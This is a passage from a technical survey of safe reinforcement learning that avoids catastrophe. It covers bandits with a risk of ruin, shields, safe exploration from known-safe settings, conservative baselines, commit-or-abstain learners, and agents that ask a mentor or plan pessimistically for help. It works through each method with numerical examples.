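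Ordinary sublinear regret is impossible in this game because early mistakes can end it. Suppose the learner's first choices raise the probability of ruin by one percentage point, and a surviving player earns 0.1 per round. Over T rounds, those choices reduce the learner's expected earnings by about 0.01 × 0.1 × T = 0.001T, which grows in proportion to T. The learner starts with no data on which choices are safer. Riou and colleagues prove that for every policy there is some game in which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

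They also derive a lower bound on the probability of ruin. Suppose each round's result is −1, 0 or 1, and option k loses with probability qₖ and wins with probability pₖ. A player who chooses that option for ever is ruined with probability (qₖ/pₖ)^B if wins are more likely than losses, and with certainty otherwise. Now divide the budget into shares B₁, B₂ and so on, one for each option. The bound is the product of the probabilities of losing each share:

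min(1, q₁/p₁)^B₁ × min(1, q₂/p₂)^B₂ × …

A policy with a lower probability of ruin than this in one game must have a higher one in some other game.

Riou and colleagues tested policies on a game with a budget of 9 and three options.

| Option | Chance of losing 1 | Chance of winning 1 | Average result | Ruin if played for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
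| C | 60% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

Option A earns the most and option B is the safest. With a share of 3 for each option, the bound is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 = 6.4%. Always playing B would be much safer, but the learner doesn't know which option is B. If it picked one blindly, it could end up always playing C.

The learner can reach the bound by dropping each option once it has lost its share, so the learner is ruined only if every option loses its share. But the learner may drop A after a few unlucky rounds and earn less for the rest of the game. Riou and colleagues therefore give the options another chance once the budget has grown to nB², where n is roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds, and again each time it grows by another nB². In this game, the budget first has to grow from 9 to 810. Their policy, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that in the long run any policy that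 earns more in one game earns less in another. The proof covers results of −1, 0 and 1 and requires the learner to know the number of rounds in advance.

This policy was ruined in 4.5% of 200 simulated games of 20,000 rounds each. The rate was 10% for UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, and 30% for Thompson sampling, which chooses each option according to how likely it is to be the best. The 4.5% is below the bound of 6.4%, but chance can easily explain that gap in 200 games.

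### When an unknown survival rate is better

If the first loss ends the game, a player who wants only to survive may have good reason to prefer an uncertain option. Suppose one option has a known survival rate of 90% per round. The other is equally likely to have a rate of 80% or 100%, and the rate never changes. Both give a 90% chance of surviving the first round, but the uncertain option gives a better chance of surviving two or more.

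| Rounds | Known rate of 90% | Equally likely 80% or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% |

The chance of surviving ten rounds with the uncertain option is about 55%, the average of 11% (0.8^10) and 100%. However many rounds there are, this chance never falls below 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the option is perfectly safe. The machine with a possible hidden flaw had better long-run prospects for the same reason. After ten safe rounds, the probability that the uncertain option is perfectly safe has risen from 50% to about 90%, and the chance of surviving the next round is 98%.

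Berry and Viscusi (1981) found in *Bernoulli two-armed bandits with geometric termination* that more prior information about an option makes it less attractive in this type of game. For example, if a player's beliefs about an option are equivalent to having seen nine successes in ten trials, the usual formula for updating such beliefs gives a 47% chance of surviving ten rounds. If they are equivalent to having seen 90 successes in 100 trials, the chance is 37%, close to the 35% for a known success rate of 90%. Berry and Viscusi also show that a player with independent options should stay with one that has succeeded. The player can't use anything learned from a failure, because a failure ends the game.

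People only partly follow this reasoning. In laboratory games where the first failure ended play, a slim majority of participants preferred the more uncertain option when the options were independent. When the options were interdependent, participants avoided uncertainty too much, and they did not improve their strategy over a series of rounds. In related experiments with repeated choices, some people updated their beliefs in the right direction but underestimated how much they could learn.

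A limit on first-round risk treats the two options alike, while a requirement of at least 50% survival over ten rounds rules out the known one. But the uncertain option is not always better. The even odds may be wrong, and a robust planner that prepares for the worst rate would judge the option by its 11% chance of survival at that rate. Choosing the uncertain option can also be dangerous for a whole fleet. If 1,000 machines use the known option, about 350 survive ten rounds. If they all use the same uncertain option, either all 1,000 survive or only about 107 do. A company that needs at least 200 working machines should choose the known option, although its expected number of survivors is lower.

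### Limits or penalties

In a known environment, a penalty for ruin and a limit on its probability can lead to the same policy. In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) use this correspondence to justify a penalty. Their algorithm estimates the value of each option by drawing repeatedly from its past rewards to simulate 100 possible futures, some of which end in ruin. They tested it in 1,000 runs with eight options, a starting budget of 0.5 and up to 500 rounds.

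| Penalty for ruin | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, which ignores ruin | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Even with no penalty, the algorithm survives more often than UCB because its simulations include the earnings that ruin would cut off. Raising the penalty up to 100 makes the algorithm more cautious and increases both survival and the final budget. Raising it further reduces the budget and hardly improves survival.

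The table also shows a practical advantage of limits. Designers who wanted 90% survival could keep raising the penalty, and the algorithm would return a policy each time without indicating that the target may be unreachable. A planner with an explicit limit can report that it found no policy within the limit. A limit also holds when rewards change, while a fixed penalty can become too small. A penalty of 1,000 points keeps the delivery robot off the direct route when that route saves 10 points, but not when it saves 100.

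Unlike a penalty, which always rewards a further reduction in risk, a limit gives the learner no reason to reduce risk below it. A learner that can earn more by taking risks will therefore tend to use the whole allowance. The simulated car with a limit of 25 on its average cost had an average of 24.4.

Choosing a limit takes judgement, because nobody can show that a 1% risk is acceptable and a 1.1% risk is not. Choosing a penalty takes the same judgement in less familiar units. The multiplier can serve as a check on the limit. If the multiplier settles far above what the delivery robot is worth to the company, the limit is stricter than the company's own losses would justify. There may still be good reasons for it, such as the safety of the crowd.

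Designers can also compare several limits before they choose one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires make the remaining budget an input to the policy and vary it during training, so users can change the limit later without retraining. In a harder driving task, they set separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. Raising all three from 0 to 15 increased the average reward from −0.3 to 14.2. Raising only the budget for touching vases to 25 gave a reward of 2.2, and raising only the budget for moving vases to 25 gave 6.6. Designers can use such figures to see how much reward they give up under each limit, but somebody still has to decide what risk the people affected should bear. Designers also need to check whether the policy keeps to the limit they chose, because the car still had an average total cost of 4.3 with all three budgets at zero.

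## Can a system learn safely on its own?

Most of the learners in the last section were given a limit on risk but found out how large the risks were by taking them. A learner that has to avoid catastrophe from its first action needs knowledge from another source. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed without such knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the system behaves. The Heaven or Hell problem illustrates this. If the learner can't consult anyone, its designers have to supply the knowledge before it starts. The designers may have a complete safety rule, a few tested settings, a trusted policy, a set of records, or only a safe way to stop.

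### Blocking forbidden actions

A *shield* is a program that checks each action against a safety rule before the system carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the drone never hits a building". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describes two ways to install a shield. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check the learner's choice and replace a forbidden action with a safe one. In the second case, the training program should credit the reward to the replacement, or the learner will associate that reward with the forbidden action.

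A shield needs a model of the environment, or at least of the part that affects safety. Suppose a bearing seizes at 100 degrees, and from 90 degrees it may seize whatever the controller does. Running fast for an hour heats the bearing by 10 or 20 degrees, while running slow doesn't heat it if it is below 90 degrees. The algorithm works backwards from the forbidden state. It marks 90 degrees as dangerous, then forbids running fast at 80 or 70 degrees, because the bearing could reach 90 or more. At 60 degrees, the worst result of running fast is 80, where running slow is still safe, so the shield permits both speeds.

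This calculation assumes that every chance event has the worst possible result. In one of the survey's simulations, a drone delivered packages while a second drone was free to chase it. The shielded learner never crashed, and it learned to deliver in a fraction of the time an unshielded one took because it didn't have to learn how to avoid collisions.

When every action carries some risk, no shield can rule out failure. Designers can instead have the shield permit an action if the lowest achievable probability of failure over the next h steps, including the action itself, is at most ε. But such a shield doesn't account for the risks the learner has already taken. With ε = 1%, it would let the delivery robot take the direct route on every trip, since the robot could always take the safe route afterwards.

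*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the shield a budget for the probability of failure. The shield permits a choice only if the expected budget afterwards, with failure counted as 1, is no larger than the current budget. A robot with a budget of 1% can therefore take the direct route only once, as under RAlph's limit.

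Their shield also works when the designers don't know the exact probabilities, because it uses past data to calculate a range for each one and plans for the worst value in that range. After 100 direct trips without incident, a shield that relied on a single best estimate would permit any number of more direct trips, while a shield that assumed a 3% risk would permit at most a one-in-three chance of a single direct trip. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates could break the safety limit, while theirs kept to it, and the learner's return rose as the shield received more data. But if the company collects that data on the real route, it loses one robot per hundred trips on average.

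*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a tool that generates the model for a simulated grid world with a single command. The tool can do this because the simulator already contains all the rules. Outside a simulator, someone has to write or learn the model, and the shield doesn't protect against dangers the model leaves out. The survey notes that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't use a model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it learns to estimate risk, and the estimate is likely to be least accurate early in training.

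### Expanding a known safe region

Engineers often can't write a complete rule for which settings are safe, but they know a few that are. A learner can start from those and move outwards if nearby settings have similar effects. According to *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), the first algorithm of this type was SafeOpt (2015), which is designed to avoid any failures during the search.

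SafeOpt needs a safety measure that is positive when a setting is safe, and a limit L on how fast the measure can change, known as a *Lipschitz constant*. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to robots, gives the rule for adding a new setting a to the safe set. Some setting z that is already in the set must satisfy

lower estimate at z − L × distance from z to a ≥ 0.

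For a cutting machine, the measure could be how many degrees the bearing stays below its temperature limit. Suppose changing the cutting speed by 1 metre per minute changes this margin by at most 2 degrees. If the margin is at least 20 degrees at 50 metres per minute, every speed up to 60 is safe. If a test at 60 then shows a margin of at least 12 degrees, the safe range extends to 66. The steps get smaller as the bearing approaches its limit.

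SafeOpt estimates the measure with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every setting, with narrower margins near tested ones. It then considers the safe settings that might be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set, called expanders, and tests the one with the widest margin of error. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that a search needs both kinds because a rule that looks only for the best setting can run many tests inside the current safe set while the true best lies outside it.

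The guarantee depends on L. If the bearing's temperature could really change by 4 degrees per metre per minute, the step from 50 to 60 could destroy it. An engineer who chooses a very large L to be careful will get tiny steps or none. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops L and relies on the statistical model's margins alone, but that model also depends on assumptions about smoothness.

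When actions change the system's state, a learner may enter a safe state that it cannot safely leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore lets the learner visit a state only if it can reach that state safely and return safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this requirement to systems where the results of moves are partly random.

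Even a perfect search of this type can miss the best setting. Suppose the machine vibrates dangerously between 65 and 70 metres per minute but runs well at 80. The learner can't cross that range in safe steps, so it never tries 80. Vignola and colleagues accept the same restriction in their guarantee, which compares the final policy only with those the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

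### Exploring from savings

A company may not know which actions are safe, but it usually has a policy that works. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that wants to test new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) expresses the limit as a fraction α of what the existing policy would have earned.

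Suppose the cutting machine earns 60 euros an hour at slow speed, and its owner accepts a shortfall of 10%. After t hours, the controller must have earned at least 54t euros. It runs the machine slowly for nine hours and earns 540 euros, which is exactly the minimum for ten hours. It can then use the tenth hour to test a new speed, even if that hour earns nothing. If the new speed earns 100 euros, the controller has a surplus of 100 euros and can test again at once. If it earns nothing, the controller must run the machine slowly for another nine hours before the next test.

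The method works because a test can cost at most one hour's earnings. If a test could cost 60,000 euros, the controller would have to save for about 10,000 hours first, and if the possible loss had no limit, it could never test anything. The method also doesn't work for harm that money can't repair.

Actions with lasting effects create another difficulty. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline policy may not immediately rebuild the savings, because the learner may have left the system in a poor state. It also explains that a learner can't guarantee it will match what the baseline would actually have earned at every moment.

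Where safety is a separate constraint, the room to explore comes from *slack*, the amount by which the baseline stays below the limit. Suppose the machine may jam in at most 5% of hours, and the baseline jams in 3%. Even if an untried speed would jam every time, the controller can use it in about 2% of hours, chosen at random, because 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 100% is just under 5%. With half the slack, it could test about half as often. Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a fallback action generally require the slack to be known in advance, and that their regret bounds are typically inversely proportional to it. Random testing is reasonable for jams, but the same rule would allow the test even if the untried speed might destroy the machine.

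Vignola and colleagues use slack more carefully. They start with a policy that stays below the cost limit by a known margin in every model consistent with their prior knowledge. Before each episode, their algorithm samples several possible models and looks for a policy that meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. The stricter limit allows for the difference between the real system and the closest sampled model.

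In two simulated balancing tasks, this method stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. A variant was also tested on a remote-controlled racing car that had to steer around a pile of tyres. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives and improved on it while staying within its limit. That limit applied to the expected total energy lost in collisions, so it permitted an occasional crash, which would matter more in a car with passengers.

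### Staying within the records

Some companies have years of records from operators who avoided accidents. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, train a learner that stays close to such behaviour. During training, either the learner works from the records alone or a hand-built safe policy chooses the actions, so the learner never tries out ideas of its own. The new policy then reweights the old one:

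new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(Q/λ),

where Q is the action's estimated long-run value and λ sets how strongly the old behaviour counts. If operators ran the machine fast in 5% of hours, and running fast is worth 40 points more than running slow, the new policy runs fast 28% of the time with λ = 20 and 74% with λ = 10. An action that never appears in the records stays very rare unless the learner greatly overestimates its value.

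Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, where a player has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and on Cart-Pole. In FrozenLake, the learned policy succeeded more often than the behaviour it had learned from, although its training data contained no falls. In Cart-Pole, it matched or beat standard methods in most settings and tilted the pole less at similar scores. In the most restricted settings, it was too cautious and scored poorly, which Lim and colleagues attribute to an imperfect estimate of the recorded behaviour.

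The method assumes that the recorded behaviour is safe, but the records may not show this. If the delivery robot has made 100 lucky trips through the crowd, the method counts the direct route as safe. Deleting the accidents from a larger record makes the problem worse, because it removes the evidence of risk and leaves the successful crossings.

### Learning from other failures

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a learner that starts with no safety knowledge. Its shield is a table, empty at first, that lists every combination of state and action that has led to a catastrophe. The learner may never repeat a listed combination. The method therefore needs one catastrophe for each combination it blocks. If a machine has 50 fatal combinations, a fleet that shares one table could lose up to 50 machines before the table is complete. Ten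 factories, each with its own table, could lose up to 500.

One test of the shield used a grid where some squares occasionally turned to lava. The learner gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The shielded version of PPO soon found the best policy and never repeated a mistake. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move, as did a learner designed to avoid the worst outcomes. When ten learners shared one table, they found the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables.

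The table works only if the environment has a limited number of distinct states and someone can identify the action that caused each catastrophe. That action may come well before the damage, as with the car that is already too close to the curb. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that accident investigators could identify the action, as they do in aviation.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that first trains in many simulated environments, where crashes do no harm. It learns to predict catastrophes and to recognise when its predictions are uncertain. In a new environment, it then scores each action by the average result over the worse half of predicted outcomes, or subtracts a penalty from the score for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. In tests with changes such as a wider car or a longer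 pole, the learner had fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. This approach reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and it can't prepare the learner for a type of accident that the simulator leaves out.

### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study how much a learner can do if it has a safe way to stop but no other fallback and no one to ask for help. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It can *commit*, which means following a policy it already has, or *abstain*, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the learner abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

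An input's distance from the origin, the point where all n numbers are zero, measures how unfamiliar the input is. Committing has a positive reward at the origin, and the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 1, committing on an input at distance 3 could therefore lose almost 3 on average, while committing on one at distance one million could lose almost a million.

In the earlier doubling example, a careless first commitment led to infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can happen whenever the average distance of the inputs is infinite. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds first, or committing with some fixed probability, doesn't help. Standard bandit algorithms make this kind of careless commitment because they begin by trying every option.

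Caution also fails when every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs are at distance T, where T is the number of rounds. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in another it always earns 1 − LT. The learner can tell the two apart only by committing. If the worlds are equally likely, a learner that commits even once has an expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, and one that never commits has an expected regret of at least T/2. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, both figures are about 5,000. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here, even though it can stop safely in every round.

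Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only within a *trusted region*, a ball around the origin with radius ln T. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average reward for each. The learner always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits unless

average reward + margin of error + L√n × w < 0.

The margin is infinite for an untested cube and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of trials. So inside the trusted region, the learner is as optimistic as any standard one and tries each option until the data show that it is harmful. This is acceptable because losses there are limited. With a million rounds and L = 1, the radius is about 14, so the expected loss from one commitment is at most about 14.

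If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs outside the region),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. Both terms grow more slowly than T. But the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. With all constants set to 1, the first term is larger than T, the most that a learner could lose by always abstaining, until T reaches about 24 million for inputs with one number. For inputs with two numbers, it takes about 10²⁰ rounds.

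The algorithm did much better than this in simulations where each input was a single number and runs lasted up to 500,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut compared it with a standard optimistic algorithm and with learners that always commit or always abstain. The optimistic algorithm also did well when very unfamiliar inputs were rare. When they were common and the reward fell with distance from the origin, as 1 − |x|, the optimistic algorithm had enormous losses. The cautious algorithm learned to commit near the origin and abstain elsewhere.

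Caution lowered the learner's score when committing was always right. In the simulation with many unfamiliar inputs, about 4.8% of all inputs fell outside the trusted region, so over 500,000 rounds the learner gave up about 24,000 points that it could have earned safely.

The algorithm must be given L, the noise level and the number of rounds in advance. A bigger problem for avoiding catastrophes is that the trusted radius grows with the length of the run, from about 7 for 1,000 rounds to 14 for a million, so the learner tolerates larger losses on longer runs. This makes sense if later gains can make up for them, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any given error becomes repairable over a long enough run. But if the harm is a death or a wrecked machine, the learner should be more cautious at each step when the run is longer.

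### Where caution fails

Abstaining is always safe in Liaw and Plaut's model, but in some tasks stopping is the most dangerous choice. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a surgical robot that stops halfway may leave a patient bleeding. In such tasks the fallback has to be a procedure, such as landing, that works only from some states. A drone with seven minutes of battery left can't reach a landing place eight minutes away. The controller therefore has to check before each move that the fallback will still work afterwards. This check requires the same backward calculation as a shield, and so it needs a model of the environment. For flight or surgery, assuming that a learner can always stop safely leaves out most of the safety problem.

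Distance from familiar cases is also hard to measure. Liaw and Plaut use ordinary geometric distance, which depends on the choice of units. If a controller records temperature in degrees and crack length in metres, a fatal crack of one centimetre adds less to the distance than a harmless change of one degree. If it doesn't record cracks, a cracked machine looks familiar. With camera images, a change in lighting can alter every pixel without affecting safety, while a child in the road alters only a few. The smoothness assumption can fail as well, since a bearing that runs well at 99 degrees may seize at 100. Engineers can sometimes derive a limit on how abrupt such changes can be from physics, but a learner can't discover it safely by testing the dangerous region.

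The third objection is that a cautious learner may never find a better policy. How much this matters depends on what the learner loses by being cautious. In another simulation from the shield survey, a drone had to fly past buildings in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour, which lowered its reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than it did without a shield. A detour is a minor loss if the alternative is a crash into an occupied building. Caution is harder to defend when inaction also does harm, for instance if a medical system withholds a treatment that would have saved the patient.

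More experience doesn't necessarily correct excessive caution. Liaw and Plaut's learner never commits outside its trusted region, so even after 500,000 rounds it has no data on what committing there would have earned.

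## How much does asking a person for help achieve?

Liaw and Plaut's learner has nobody to ask about unfamiliar inputs. A learner with a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can show it what to do, can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. But asking about every decision would save the mentor no work, so the learner has to determine which decisions it can safely make by itself.

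### Learning from a mentor's example

In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the learner sees an input at each of T steps, such as the temperature of a bearing, and either picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does the same. Every action has a *payoff* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of surviving the whole run, and the learner's regret is

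(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs).

If the mentor would have a 99.9% chance of surviving the run and the learner has a 98% chance, the regret is 0.019. The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question to approach zero as runs get longer.

The learner never observes a payoff. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody learns that no crash happened, but not whether the risk was 1% or 30%. All the learner's information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as asking again. If the learner faces input x and copies the mentor's action from input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action at x by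 at most

L × distance between x and x′.

Suppose L is 0.001 per degree, and the mentor runs the cutting machine slowly at 82 degrees. If the learner also runs it slowly at 84 degrees, its risk of catastrophe is at most 0.002 higher than the mentor's would be at that temperature.

The distance between inputs has to reflect what is dangerous. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues compare two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail when distance is measured in millimetres but still hold for a description that puts the two spots far apart. The learner only needs a reliable measure of how far the current input is from the nearest relevant earlier one, and doesn't need to know L or have this description.

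Some assumption like this is necessary. Without one, a single departure from the mentor's policy could make catastrophe certain, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

Local generalization alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner's questions become rare as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

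The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is safe at the edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section provides no information about the next.

Suppose there are a million steps, 20,000 sections and 10,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner asks no questions in at least half the sections. About 500,000 inputs fall in those sections, where the learner can only guess. It therefore picks the dangerous action about 250,000 times. The average risk of that action is one in 80,000, so the learner's chance of surviving is about e^(−250,000/80,000), or 4%.

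The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections, the learner would have to guess almost everywhere, but each section would be so narrow that the dangerous action would carry little risk. A learner that was wrong at every step would still survive with a probability of about 78%. The proof uses more sections than questions but fewer sections than steps, which is always possible if questions become rare.

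### When a mentor's policy can be learned

The mentor in this proof follows a policy with a separate arbitrary rule for every section. Real mentors may follow simpler rules, such as "run slowly above a certain temperature". Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough in either of two senses.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of actions. It is 1 for temperature thresholds, because at any one temperature some thresholds give "fast" and others give "slow", but no threshold gives "slow" at a lower temperature and "fast" at a higher one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are partly random, so that no narrow range of inputs is much more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution.

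If an opponent can choose each input exactly, it can keep picking temperatures between the highest known "fast" and the lowest known "slow", and the learner may be wrong every time. In this case the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale, but at most 9 if there are only 1,000 possible thresholds, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining thresholds rules out at least half of them with every mistake.

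The algorithm combines two reasons for asking:

- It asks at random with a fixed probability. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the class. After a random question, it reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor, and it usually draws its next policy according to these weights. This is a version of *Hedge*, a standard learning algorithm, and it limits the number of mistakes.
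- It also asks when its proposed action is unfamiliar. Suppose the current policy proposes running fast at 78 degrees. The algorithm looks up the nearest recorded temperature at which the mentor ran the machine fast. If that is 60 degrees, the algorithm asks, even if the mentor ran the machine slowly at 77. This limits the harm that any one mistake can do.

In an example with a million steps, each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The algorithm asks for help at random on 10% of steps, and also whenever the nearest relevant record is more than 0.0001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most one in 10,000 to the risk, so the total extra risk is about 1%. In general, with n numbers in each input, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

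Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm has to update a weight for every policy on its list. In this example, the proof allows for up to 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ if it is 3.

### From survival to reward

A machine that never runs is safe but produces nothing. In their follow-up, Plaut and colleagues therefore study MDPs in which some actions are irreversible and the learner, which gets only one run, must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. They measure regret by comparing the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

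The proof starts from an ordinary learning algorithm and extends its guarantee in three steps, called reductions:

1. The ordinary algorithm expects to hear the right answer after every decision. The new version asks at random steps and trains only on those answers. If it asks on 3% of steps, it makes roughly 33 times as many mistakes over the full run as the original makes on the steps with answers.
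2. The learner also asks whenever its proposed action is unfamiliar. This limits the harm from each mistake, so the total chance of catastrophe stays close to the mentor's.
3. Any learner with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. Over T steps, its loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on its total extra risk.

The third reduction is the surprising one, because avoiding catastrophe in a particular task doesn't usually bring high reward. The reduction works here because the learner never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose a payoff function in which "catastrophe" means reaching worse states than the mentor would have. The guarantee then limits the reward lost through bad states, and local generalization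 limits the reward lost through bad actions in the states the learner reaches.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner has no records at the first step, so every action is unfamiliar. It asks the mentor for help and goes to Heaven if the mentor does. If the mentor chooses Hell, the learner goes there too and has no regret. The algorithm never observes rewards, so it can't discover that a mentor is too cautious. If the mentor runs the machine slowly at temperatures where running fast would be safe, the learner will too.

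### The price of more measurements

In the follow-up, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a state. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measurements per state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring that share down to 10% |
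|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

At one decision per second, 10¹² steps take about 32,000 years. The learner needs so many answers because it must have a nearby example for almost any state it might meet. If each state is described by ten measurements, halving the distance within which an example counts as nearby can multiply the number of examples needed by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

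These are upper limits for the worst case. A machine with ten sensors may spend nearly all its time in a small range of states, and records from past operators could replace many of the questions. But the guarantee itself is unlikely to be useful for a system that sees through a camera. The follow-up describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It requires too much computation and relies on perfect measurement of distances, and recognising unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

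### Starting from a list of possible worlds

Other researchers replace local generalization with prior beliefs about the environment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it has at least a small chance of taking an optimal action.

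The learner regularly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the learner takes the action, which is very probably safe because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the advisor and watches. For example, if the advisor never runs the machine fast at 80 degrees under one plausible hypothesis, the learner delegates at that temperature until it has seen the advisor run the machine fast there or has dropped the hypothesis for other reasons.

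This learner can do better than its advisor, because it learns from the advisor which speeds are safe and works out the most productive one itself. An advisor that picks at random among safe speeds is therefore good enough. Kosoy proves that the learner's average loss, compared with the best possible policy, approaches zero in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The guarantee applies only to reward, so it doesn't protect against harm that the reward leaves out.

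Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor takes an optimal action at least 10% of the time, and the unspecified constant in the bound is 1. The bound then guarantees a loss below 10% only when the learner plans about 280 billion steps ahead.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much larger set of beliefs. Its agent can start with an infinite list of world-models, such as all those that a computer could simulate, and the models may depend on the entire past. The true world must be on the list, and the mentor's policy must be on a similar list of policies. The agent keeps the most probable world-models, adding them in order until they account for a share β of its belief, say 95%, and plans for the worst of these. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this pessimistic plan, and it always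 asks if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety theorem shows that, for any event simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

The proof relies on a "twin" of the true world-model. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, the data fit both models equally well. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

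The required β can be very high. Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of one in 1,000, and the twin is 100 times less probable. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause the event, β has to be at least 99.99999%.

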